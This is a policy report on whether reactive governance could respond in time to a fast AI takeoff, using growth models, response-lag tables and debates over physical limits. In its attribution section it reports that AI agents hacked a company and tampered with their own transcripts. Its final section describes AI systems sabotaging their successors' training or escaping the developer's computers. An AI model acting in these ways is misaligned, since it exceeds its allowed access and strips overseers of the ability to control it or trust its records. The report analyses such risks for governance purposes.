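# Reactive regulation, liability and public pressure under a fast AI takeoff

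## What a fast takeoff is and why response time matters

A takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody has observed one, and writers have considered lengths from minutes to centuries. The length matters for law and policy because governments usually regulate a technology after something has gone wrong. A drug injures patients, the victims sue, newspapers report it, and legislators write a rule to prevent it from happening again. This is reactive governance, in which rules, lawsuits and public pressure begin only once people have seen a harm or an incident. Ex ante governance consists of rules, powers and commitments that people settle before the harm occurs. Several writers on AI argue that reactive governance cannot work in a takeoff lasting months or weeks, because the takeoff would be over before the response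 arrived.

### Speeds of takeoff

The usual terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, still uses these categories. Bostrom also described the political responses each speed would allow. Decades would be enough to negotiate treaties, train experts and try one approach after another. In months or a few years, people could not build new political systems, but they could apply existing ones to the new problem. In hours or days, the outcome would depend entirely on preparations already in place, and people might lose control before anyone noticed anything unusual.

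In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, used a somewhat longer figure. He assumed that a self-improving AI, once past a critical point, becomes superintelligent in "weeks or less". *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes the line as representative of the fast-takeoff position, which it argues against.

In recent papers, a fast takeoff mostly means years of progress compressed into months. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven acceleration that fits years of AI advances into months or less. They describe a process of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. Their group includes Geoffrey Hinton,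 Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the idea is no longer confined to philosophers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a similar compression of science and technology at large, with decades of development taking place in years or months.

Bostrom would call a four-month takeoff moderate, while Luuk would call it slow and reserve "fast" for takeoffs that last from minutes to a couple of weeks. In this report, "fast takeoff" means one that takes months or less, which is the useful cut-off for law and policy because major legislation usually takes longer.

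Some researchers define takeoff speed by economic growth rather than by AI capability. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Sarma and colleagues point out that this measure and Bostrom's can differ when capability rises inside a laboratory before the developer deploys anything. Economic statistics would then show little even though the takeoff was under way, which is a problem for any government that waits for visible effects.

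### The argument and its premises

The case against relying on reaction has four premises.

1. Reactive governance starts from a visible event.
2. Each step from that event to a binding measure takes time.
3. A fast takeoff leaves less time than the steps need.
4. Some of the outcomes that a takeoff could bring cannot be undone.

If all four hold, a government that relies on reaction alone will come too late for some outcomes that it cannot afterwards repair.

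Premise 1 is close to a definition and few people would dispute premise 2, so the disagreement is mostly about premise 3. Chan and colleagues accept it. They expect progress during an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, and conclude that governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. Many who resist this conclusion accept the reasoning but deny that progress will be that fast. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which catalogues the arguments that speakers on both sides make about AI risk, includes an optimistic argument that recursive self-improvement requires specialised computing infrastructure, which takes years to build, so society has time to observe, debate and respond.

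Premise 4 is why lateness matters so much. Most late regulation is still worth having, because a rule written after one bad drug protects the next patients. But if people lose control of AI systems far more capable than themselves, there may be no later case for a new rule to prevent. The precautionary principle in international law rests on a similar idea. It holds that when delay may have irreversible consequences, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that this principle already obliges states to act on the risk of human extinction from AI. Premise 4 doesn't apply to everything that worries governments, though. Fraud, job losses and most cyberattacks can still be remedied late, so the argument is much weaker for those harms, even if takeoff is fast.

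### From event to binding measure

The response lag is the time from an event to a binding measure. It has five parts, and different factors determine how long each one takes.

Detection lasts until somebody recognises what the sign means. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) attributes some of the lag in regulation to a lack of systematic indicators for monitoring risk. Indicators that do exist can change quickly. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures on how much of its research and development work AI completes while people supervise only at a high level. The share was 1% in March 2026 and had reached 26% by August. A yearly survey could miss most of such a rise.

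The disclosure stage lasts until the people who know what is happening tell someone with the power to act. Developers use new systems internally before releasing them, and Chan and colleagues warn that developers could substantially automate AI research without outsiders knowing. Some companies voluntarily publish indicators, but coverage is uneven.

Attribution means working out what caused the event and who is responsible for it. A court needs this before it can award damages, and a regulator needs it to know what to prohibit. AI systems may themselves slow attribution. For example, the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 also tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

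Deciding how to respond also takes time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Part of the delay is deliberate. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of expert opinion on European AI policy, notes that democratic decisions are slow because they require consulting all groups in society. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that new treaties and institutions can also take years to negotiate, and that superintelligence would not necessarily speed this up dramatically.

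Courts have the same difficulty. In 2008, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator in Europe, asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop it from starting because it might destroy the Earth. The court refused an interim order, and a spokesperson said that a decision on the merits could take several years. If the opponents had been right, that decision would have come too late. The court could rule quickly on the interim order only because it already had a procedure for such requests.

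Enforcement time is how long a measure takes to have an effect in practice. Inspectors have to get into facilities, companies appeal, and operators have to shut down the right machines.

A response comes in time only if its lag is shorter than the time between the first recognisable sign and the point of no return, after which no measure could prevent the outcome. The lag is the sum of the five parts, or less if some of them overlap, as when legislators draft a bill while investigators are still working.

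The time governments have to respond can be longer or shorter than the takeoff itself. A warning shot, meaning an incident with limited harm that reveals the possibility of a much worse one, might come a year before takeoff begins and give them far more time than the takeoff would. Secrecy inside a developer reduces the time they have. The point of no return may also come well before capability stops rising, which would leave them less time to act.

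People also won't be certain, at the time, when the interval begins or ends. Chan and colleagues concede that a precise working definition of an intelligence explosion is left to future work. Sarma and colleagues propose that governments set concrete triggers in advance, such as AI systems having substantially automated more than half of AI research. A trigger like this could make detection faster because officials wouldn't have to argue about whether the sign counts.

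### A worked example

Suppose the first recognisable sign is an internal test in which an AI system does most of the design work for its successor, and the point of no return comes 26 weeks later. The table compares three responses, in weeks. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | New law | Existing power to order a halt | Existing power plus a duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 | 3 | 1 |
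| Disclosure | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Attribution | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Decision | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| Enforcement | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 51 | 18 | 9 |

The new law arrives 25 weeks too late. Faster investigation would not make it on time, because the decision alone takes longer than the whole interval. An agency that already has the power to order a halt finishes with eight weeks to spare. If the interval shrinks to 12 weeks, that agency is also late, unless developers have a duty to report what they find. At two weeks, which is within Yudkowsky's range, all three responses fail, and only a measure already in force when the sign appears could help.

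So among responses triggered by an event, the argument is strongest against those that need new legislation and weaker against standing institutions, which already have staff, legal powers and access when an emergency begins. Bostrom's remark that people in a moderate takeoff could apply existing systems but not build new ones amounts to the same point.

### Reaction and expectation

A law passed after a disaster has no effect until it is in force, so the timing test applies to it directly.

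The threat of a lawsuit can make a firm take care before an accident happens, even if a court would need five years to decide the case. Fear of a fine or a public outcry may restrain a firm in the same way. A slow court is therefore not in itself a reason to think that liability fails in a fast takeoff. Sarma and colleagues list liability concerns among the reasons people give for expecting slow AI adoption, and those concerns can slow adoption before anyone has won a case. However, they mainly affect sale and use. A developer that runs a system only inside the company has no customers for that system who might sue, and a takeoff could begin inside a company.

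A fast takeoff stops expected liability from deterring a firm only if something else is also true of that firm. It may be unable to pay the damages a court could award ("judgment-proof"), and so have little to fear from a larger claim. It may think that no court will be able to make it pay after a takeoff, or that being first is worth any later penalty. Or it may not foresee the harm. Each of these claims about the firm's finances or beliefs needs its own evidence, because a fast takeoff makes some of them more plausible but does not prove any.

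Response time also affects how firms behave beforehand. A penalty that everyone expects to come only after the point of no return gives a firm little reason to avoid reaching that point. It still gives the firm a reason to avoid smaller accidents before then, and some of the same precautions may help with both.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

Worries about the timing of control are older than AI policy. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the best-known version in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). This is because the technology has by then become part of the economy and the social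 fabric, according to another passage reproduced in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, puts more weight on the groups that form around a technology and have an interest in its continuing.

In Collingridge's account, society loses control of a technology through entrenchment, which is usually gradual. In a fast takeoff, society could lose control before any entrenched groups had formed, because there would be too little time to act between learning enough and it being too late.

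Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma he described, including keeping several technical options open, making systems less sensitive to error and preferring decisions that people can later correct. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. People need time to notice a mistake before they can correct it, so in a fast takeoff they would have to put such measures in place beforehand.

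A related idea from law is the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than legal rules, leaving some rules out of date and some problems without rules. This already happens at the current speed of AI progress, without a takeoff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of rules that base a developer's duties on the amount of compute, or processing capacity, used to train a system. Developers have since found ways to raise capability by using more compute when the system runs, which may make the training thresholds less effective.

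The same example shows the opposite risk, that rules made early may be wrong. One expert in *Governing rapid technological change* remarked that the European Union's AI Act took several years to draft and that many still saw it as rushed and too early. Early rules can also last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the last significant international agreement on outer space stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. They give this as a reason to set good norms now, but a bad norm could last just as long. Chan and colleagues, who want powers over AI research set up in advance, warn that a badly designed power could let a government slow every company except a favoured one.

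If takeoff is slow, waiting a few years for better knowledge does little harm and may prevent a bad rule. If it lasts months, the same wait could mean that a rule comes too late to help. How to weigh the risk of regulating too early against that of regulating too late therefore depends heavily on how long a takeoff would probably last, which researchers have tried to estimate with growth models.

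## What growth models say about the length of a takeoff

Growth models come from economics, where they describe how research effort turns into better technology. They can show how progress would speed up once AI systems did the research, and how long it would take to become too fast for governments to follow. They cannot predict when a takeoff will begin.

### The software feedback loop

Most of the recent growth models focus on software, meaning the algorithms, training data and code that determine how much ability a developer gets out of its chips. A developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once. Better chips help too, but factories and data centres take years to build.

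The loop is recursive self-improvement through software alone. Discoveries by AI systems make the next systems more capable or reduce the compute they need, so the developer can run better AI researchers, or more of them, on the same chips.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large such a workforce could be. OpenAI's chips can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the daily output by that figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the token count per day of work is wrong by a factor of ten. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than today's, and it leaves open whether millions of researchers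 could usefully work on the same problem at once.

### Returns to research effort

Even a huge workforce might not speed progress up for long, because researchers find the easy ideas first. The models set these two forces against each other. If S is the level of software and E the amount of research labour, then

rate of increase of S = constant × E^λ × S^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at the same time, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

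Now suppose that AI does all of the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to S. The growth rate of S, its percentage increase per year, is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so growth speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles once. If r is 1.4, doubling the workforce improves software enough to more than double the workforce again. If r is 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, it falls even though AI does all the research.

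Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data in three subfields of AI, and Chan and colleagues rely on their figures. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are much wider: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values at which progress would fade.

The central figures may also be too high or too low. Developers were adding compute very quickly in the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to better ideas may have come from the added compute, which would make r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make r too low. Ho and Whitfill had to measure research labour by counting the people named on published papers, a rough proxy that could push the result either way. The evidence favours an r above 1 but does not establish it.

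### How the pace changes over time

Chan and colleagues calculate that, if r stays at the central estimates and nothing else slows progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

A simple version of the calculation shows where the time goes. Let software grow at the rate g = g0 × S^k, where g0 is the rate at the moment of full automation, S starts at 1, and k is λ − β. Because g depends on S, and S grows at the rate g, the growth rate itself rises at k × g². It follows that 1/g, which is proportional to the time needed for a fixed amount of progress, falls in a straight line:

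1/g = 1/g0 − k × t

The pace is ten times the starting pace when 1/g has fallen by nine tenths, at t = 0.9/(k × g0). At t = 1/(k × g0), 1/g reaches zero and growth in the model becomes infinite.

The paper's supplement puts λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, so k is 0.39. The first doubling of software takes 4.5 months, which corresponds to a g0 of about 1.62 a year. Growth then reaches ten times its initial pace after 17 months and diverges after 19. With k at 0.33 and g0 at 1.8, these times become 18 and 20 months. The table uses the supplement's values and is an illustration rather than a forecast.

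| Pace compared with the start | Months since full automation | Time needed for a year's progress at the starting pace | Weeks left before the model diverges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0 | 52 weeks | 83 |
| 2× | 9.5 | 26 weeks | 41 |
| 5× | 15.2 | 10 weeks | 17 |
| 10× | 17.1 | 5 weeks | 8 |
| 50× | 18.6 | 1 week | under 2 |

The pace of progress doubles only after half of the period has passed. Most of the progress comes late. Software is about 6 times better than at the start when the pace has doubled, and about 370 times better when the pace has increased tenfold. In models of this kind, a takeoff measured in "weeks" is the end of a process that has already run for more than a year.

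When governments start to respond therefore matters a great deal. The earlier worked example used invented response times of 51 weeks for a new law, 18 weeks for an existing power to order a halt, and 9 weeks if developers also had a duty to report. Even if the point of no return came as late as divergence, the new law would arrive in time only if the process leading to it began within about seven months of full automation, when the pace was still less than 1.7 times the starting pace. The existing power would be in time if officials began to act before the pace reached about 4.6 times the starting pace. Once the pace had reached ten times the starting pace, it would be too late to begin any of the three.

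A tenfold pace also leaves people less time to make each decision. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology in general to everyone being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The timetable is sensitive to its inputs. Models of this type normally cap λ at 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, but the supplement's average is 1.40. Applying that cap with r unchanged delays the tenfold pace from 17 months to about 23. The 17-month estimate could also be too long, because the calculation starts from today's pace and millions of AI researchers might raise that pace as soon as they started work.

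S does not measure intelligence directly. In the simplest reading, making software 370 times better lets a developer run 370 times as many AI researchers of the same ability. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter. How a rise in S would translate into a system far beyond human ability is still an open question.

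### Compute as a bottleneck

The timetable assumes that more researchers are enough. But AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which uses a lot of compute. If they have ten times as many ideas and the same number of chips, most of the ideas may have to wait to be tested.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how serious the compute bottleneck is. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024, while compute became much cheaper relative to wages. How strongly the firms shifted towards compute indicates the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for scarce compute. If it is below 1, compute limits progress however many researchers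 there are, and an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would need ideas to get easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

Counting research compute directly gave a σ of 2.58, which made a software-driven explosion look possible. Counting the number of experiments a firm could run at the scale of its largest models gave a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and means that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. Those experiments become more expensive as the largest models grow, even though each unit of compute gets cheaper.

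Neither result deserves much confidence. They rest on only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that if the ratio changed much over time, the result for large experiments could be badly wrong. Still, the results raise a useful question, which is whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments to improve large models. Chan and colleagues note that extrapolation from very small scales already works in some cases, and that AI may be able to discover better methods of extrapolation.

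### Tasks that AI cannot do, and data

People may remain necessary for part of the research, which would limit how much AI can increase research capacity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for this limit. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and the human workforce is L, research capacity cannot exceed L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), even with unlimited compute. Here σ, which is below 1, describes how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. If σ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, automating 90% of tasks can increase research capacity at most 100-fold, and automating 99% at most 10,000-fold. A few human tasks can therefore hold back the whole process, but the limit rises steeply as AI takes over the last of them.

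Uneven automation could also produce a temporary burst of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) gives the example of low-level code that runs at 50% of a chip's possible efficiency. AI may improve it quickly, but only by a factor of two. If AI helps mainly with problems like this one, progress accelerates until they are solved and is then limited again by the work that AI doesn't speed up. A government that tracks only the pace of progress could mistake this burst for the start of a takeoff.

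Data may run short in some fields but not in others. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 there will be too little internet text to sustain even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly replaced this text by letting models generate attempts and learn from the ones that work. This method suits AI research, where a computer can check many of the results quickly, but not biology, which depends more on physical experiments.

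### Training time and the length of each loop

The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but a developer has to design a system, train it and put it to work before it can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that it changes what kind of growth is possible.

In a 1985 thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster machines, they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. After four years they have completed infinitely many doublings. This happens only because the time each loop takes shrinks towards zero. If a loop can never take less than some minimum time, the developer completes a limited number of loops before any given date. Each loop adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite. Progress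 can still be faster than exponential, but capability no longer becomes infinite at 19 months.

Training runs can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers can partly avoid this delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by finding ways to train faster, though it is unclear how much time either approach can save.

A slow loop gives governments more time, but it could also make each step larger. At ten times today's pace, a three-month loop would put two and a half years of progress into one generation of models. Reactive governance depends on learning from the harm done by systems of intermediate ability, and Ord warns that large jumps between models would remove society's opportunity to do so.

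### What developers and outside evaluators have measured

None of these models describes the present, because AI does not yet do all AI research. In August, even after the steep rise at Anthropic, AI was completing only about a quarter of the company's research and development work with just high-level supervision. AI was already writing over 80% of the company's code in May, but code is a poor measure of research. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out in a July note that AI may write longer code for the same function, and that people now produce a lot of low-value code they would never have written by hand.

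OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, the company's research staff used 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every day of human work. Yet a human had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

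The most direct outside evidence on pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that growth on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

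That last figure matters most for the feedback loop, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that releasing it could help competitors. A doubling alone does not prove that AI caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier near-doubling to April 2024, around the time when developers began training models to reason at length. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research, so even specialists with access to private data may not agree on when a takeoff has started.

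Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers from the doubling that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold. Progress also depends on compute for experiments and training, so doubling the output takes a far larger increase in researchers' labour. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

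AI could double the pace of progress once without causing it to keep accelerating. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each gain in capability has to raise research productivity enough to bring the next gain sooner. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity would have to rise 15% for each point on Epoch's capabilities index, and that it has risen about 9% per point since coding agents came into use. They stress that the data are poor and that the 9% figure has been rising. They also made their estimate in September, before METR's assessment, so it seems to describe the recent past better than the end of 2026.

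If full automation began from twice the pace assumed in the table, every interval in the table would halve. The tenfold increase would take between eight and nine months, and a government that waited for the pace to double again would have about 20 weeks left.

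## The objection that physical and social limits leave more time

The intervals in the growth models describe AI research and don't show how quickly better AI would change anything outside the laboratory. Some writers think those changes would take decades. If they are right, the point of no return may come years after any burst of research, and courts, legislatures and markets would have time to respond in their usual way.

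### AI as normal technology

The best-known statement of this view is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, so they expect it to transform the economy. They argue that methods, such as large language models, can improve suddenly, but applications, the products companies build from those methods, take longer. Adoption is slower still, because people and organisations have to change how they work.

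Much of the evidence for this objection is historical. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by collecting data from their own driving, but they took more than two decades because developers could not safely expand each round very fast. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now more than two years old, and the historical cases show only that earlier technologies spread slowly.

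Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff, but most of their argument would still hold if one happened. They allow that AI might speed up research on AI methods without limit, but argue that benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Someone who holds this view could accept every number in the growth models and still deny that governments will run out of time.

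They therefore favour resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. Examples include better cyber defences and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They think that precautionary rules suit AI poorly, because nobody can reliably identify the risks before deployment, and that liability suits it somewhat better. Even so, resilience is partly an ex ante policy, since a hospital has to secure its network before an attack, however slowly AI spreads through the economy.

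The essay leaves out military AI and describes what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities. The case against relying on reaction depends on less likely but much worse outcomes, which can matter even to people who expect slow progress. According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil has a median date of 2040 for full automation but still sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, on the other side of the debate, puts that chance above 50%.

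### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said in 2026

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, narrows the argument in two places. First, it separates jobs from attacks. Slow adoption explains why AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, but attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. The danger from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They still prefer resilience to restrictions on releasing models, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. Second, they concede that the US government has done little to build that resilience, which requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies. This concession weakens the original essay's reassurance, since extra time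 helps only if governments use it.

The other change concerns recursive self-improvement. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. In September, he responded to Anthropic's figures on the share of its research that AI was completing. He argued that many software teams already let AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. People do the work between tasks, which is hard to specify, and this keeps them in control.

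Narayanan made an exception for a closed loop in which AI improves itself without people. He wrote that the balance between humans and AI "can break" in such a loop, and called it a better target for regulation than compute thresholds. In 2025 he and Kapoor had approved of regulators focusing on how people use AI rather than on how companies develop it. A rule about closed-loop research would apply to a developer's internal work, before any release. Narayanan thinks such a loop is still a long way off, but he has moved closer to Chan and colleagues on where to regulate.

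*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In the organisation's first results, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Chan and colleagues, however, cite an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a top machine-learning conference, where standards are usually lower than for the main programme. Neither result is strong evidence of how well AI can do research inside a developer, where success often means measurably improving a model and does not require a persuasive paper.

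### Experiments that intelligence cannot hurry

Luuk's November 2026 paper makes the physical version of the objection more exact. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, assumes that a superintelligent system already exists and asks how quickly it could cause a catastrophe. The argument is therefore about the speed of impact and leaves the speed of capability growth open. A fast catastrophe would follow if all of these conditions held, with "quickly" meaning between minutes and a couple of weeks:

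1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It already has the knowledge it needs, or it can acquire that knowledge quickly.
3. It can quickly turn the knowledge into control over something dangerous.
4. Knowledge and control together make it able to cause a catastrophe.
5. It quickly misuses that ability.

(Luuk counts six conditions, because the paper treats having knowledge and acquiring it separately.)

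Luuk mainly disputes the idea that the system could acquire new knowledge quickly. However clever a hypothesis about the physical world is, somebody still has to test it. Chemists need days or weeks to synthesise a candidate drug, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012.

A simple formula shows how much intelligence helps in such a search. Suppose that a researcher picks the best available hypothesis with probability q and otherwise picks one at random. If a share p of all the hypotheses would lead to progress, the chance that the next test is productive is q + (1 − q)p. A more intelligent researcher therefore finds the next productive hypothesis faster by the factor

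speedup = [q_high + (1 − q_high)p] / [q_low + (1 − q_low)p]

As p approaches zero, this ratio approaches q_high/q_low and never exceeds it. Luuk's values of 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for a "regular" researcher give a limit of 9. With these values, the superintelligence is 1.7 times as fast if half of all hypotheses are productive, 4.8 times as fast if one in ten is, and 8.3 times as fast if one in a hundred is. In Luuk's simulations, the speedup between these two levels ranged from 1.8 to 8.9.

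The algebra is right, but the ceiling is low because q is assumed to be 0.1 for a regular researcher and, as a probability, cannot exceed 1. With a nearly random searcher as the baseline, the ceiling is 1,000, and the simulations produced a speedup of 82. Nobody has measured where human scientists fall on this scale.

Luuk also assumes that a test takes the same time whoever designs it, and the simulated researcher runs one test at a time. Good scientists often answer several questions with one experiment, or replace a slow experiment with a calculation. Thousands of AI researchers could run tests in parallel if they had the laboratories. Luuk replies that many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. This does limit parallel work, but how much is an empirical question, and the answer varies by field.

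The length of a test matters more than the speedup. In the physical scenario without safeguards, a perfect searcher needed 902 units of time, or about nine tests of 100 units each. That is more than two years if each test takes three months, but about nine days if each takes a day, which is fast by Luuk's definition. The simulation doesn't show which test length is realistic for any actual weapon or technology.

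Slow experiments would not rule out every fast catastrophe, because Luuk's conditions for one are sufficient but not necessary. The system might already have the knowledge it needs, or it might work in a purely digital setting, where tests run at the speed of computers. Luuk acknowledges both routes and proposes mandatory approvals, physical keys and a separation of duties so that no single compromised person or account can authorise a dangerous action. In the digital simulations, approval delays cut the superintelligence's advantage over the regular researcher from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, but the simulated system never tries to get round the approvals. Luuk accepts that such controls fail if a system gets past them and acts before people can respond, and that containment for a fast takeoff has to be in place in advance. The paper disputes how fast a catastrophe could happen, but it still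 proposes ex ante measures.

### Social constraints before takeoff

Another version of the objection is that a developer depends on many people and institutions: researchers who could resign, investors who pay for the next data centre, insurers, cloud companies, electricity suppliers, and courts that enforce its contracts. Most of these can refuse to cooperate without waiting for a new law, and the developer needs them for years before a takeoff begins. On this view, most of their influence comes during those years, when they can change what the developer builds, so asking only whether a lawsuit or a staff revolt could stop a takeoff within six weeks overlooks most of it.

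Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is self-driving cars. Cruise put its cars on the road more aggressively than Waymo, had a worse safety record, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. They think poor safety helped cause both failures. However, car crashes happen in public, their causes are fairly easy to establish, and a regulator already had the power to revoke Cruise's licence. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a harm and neither markets nor regulators did much. AI research inside a company is more like social media in this respect, and outsiders can see even less of it.

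Some investors may also object to a pause because they have paid for rapid progress, though others may demand caution because they fear an accident. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its November stock market listing, and describes an intelligence explosion as one of the promises of the AI boom.

Employees have the most influence while the company cannot do its research without them. That influence shrinks as AI takes over the work, so it would be weakest during a takeoff. Suppliers have a similar problem, because a feedback loop in software can run on chips the developer already has, so withholding new ones would not stop it. Chan and colleagues argue more broadly that checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. The social constraints are real,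 but people would have to use them early, when the evidence of danger is weakest and much of it is still inside the company.

### Where slow adoption does not help

A developer can use its system for research without waiting for the public to adopt it. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI automates, because it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success and offers a large competitive advantage. AI companies also know their own workflows better than anyone else's. Slow adoption by hospitals or law firms is therefore weak evidence of how quickly AI developers will adopt AI.

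Physical limits can also slow the defence more than the attack. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to obtain materials and equipment and learn practical skills, and governments can intervene at each of those steps. But once a virus is spreading, it copies itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. Chan and colleagues think cyberattacks and the defences against them could both move at the speed of AI.

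People could also lose control of AI systems early and see the effects late. The systems could sabotage the training of their successors, or copies could keep running outside the developer's computers. Years might pass before either caused visible damage, and by then it might be too late to regain control. Luuk's chain doesn't count this as a fast catastrophe, because the misuse comes slowly.

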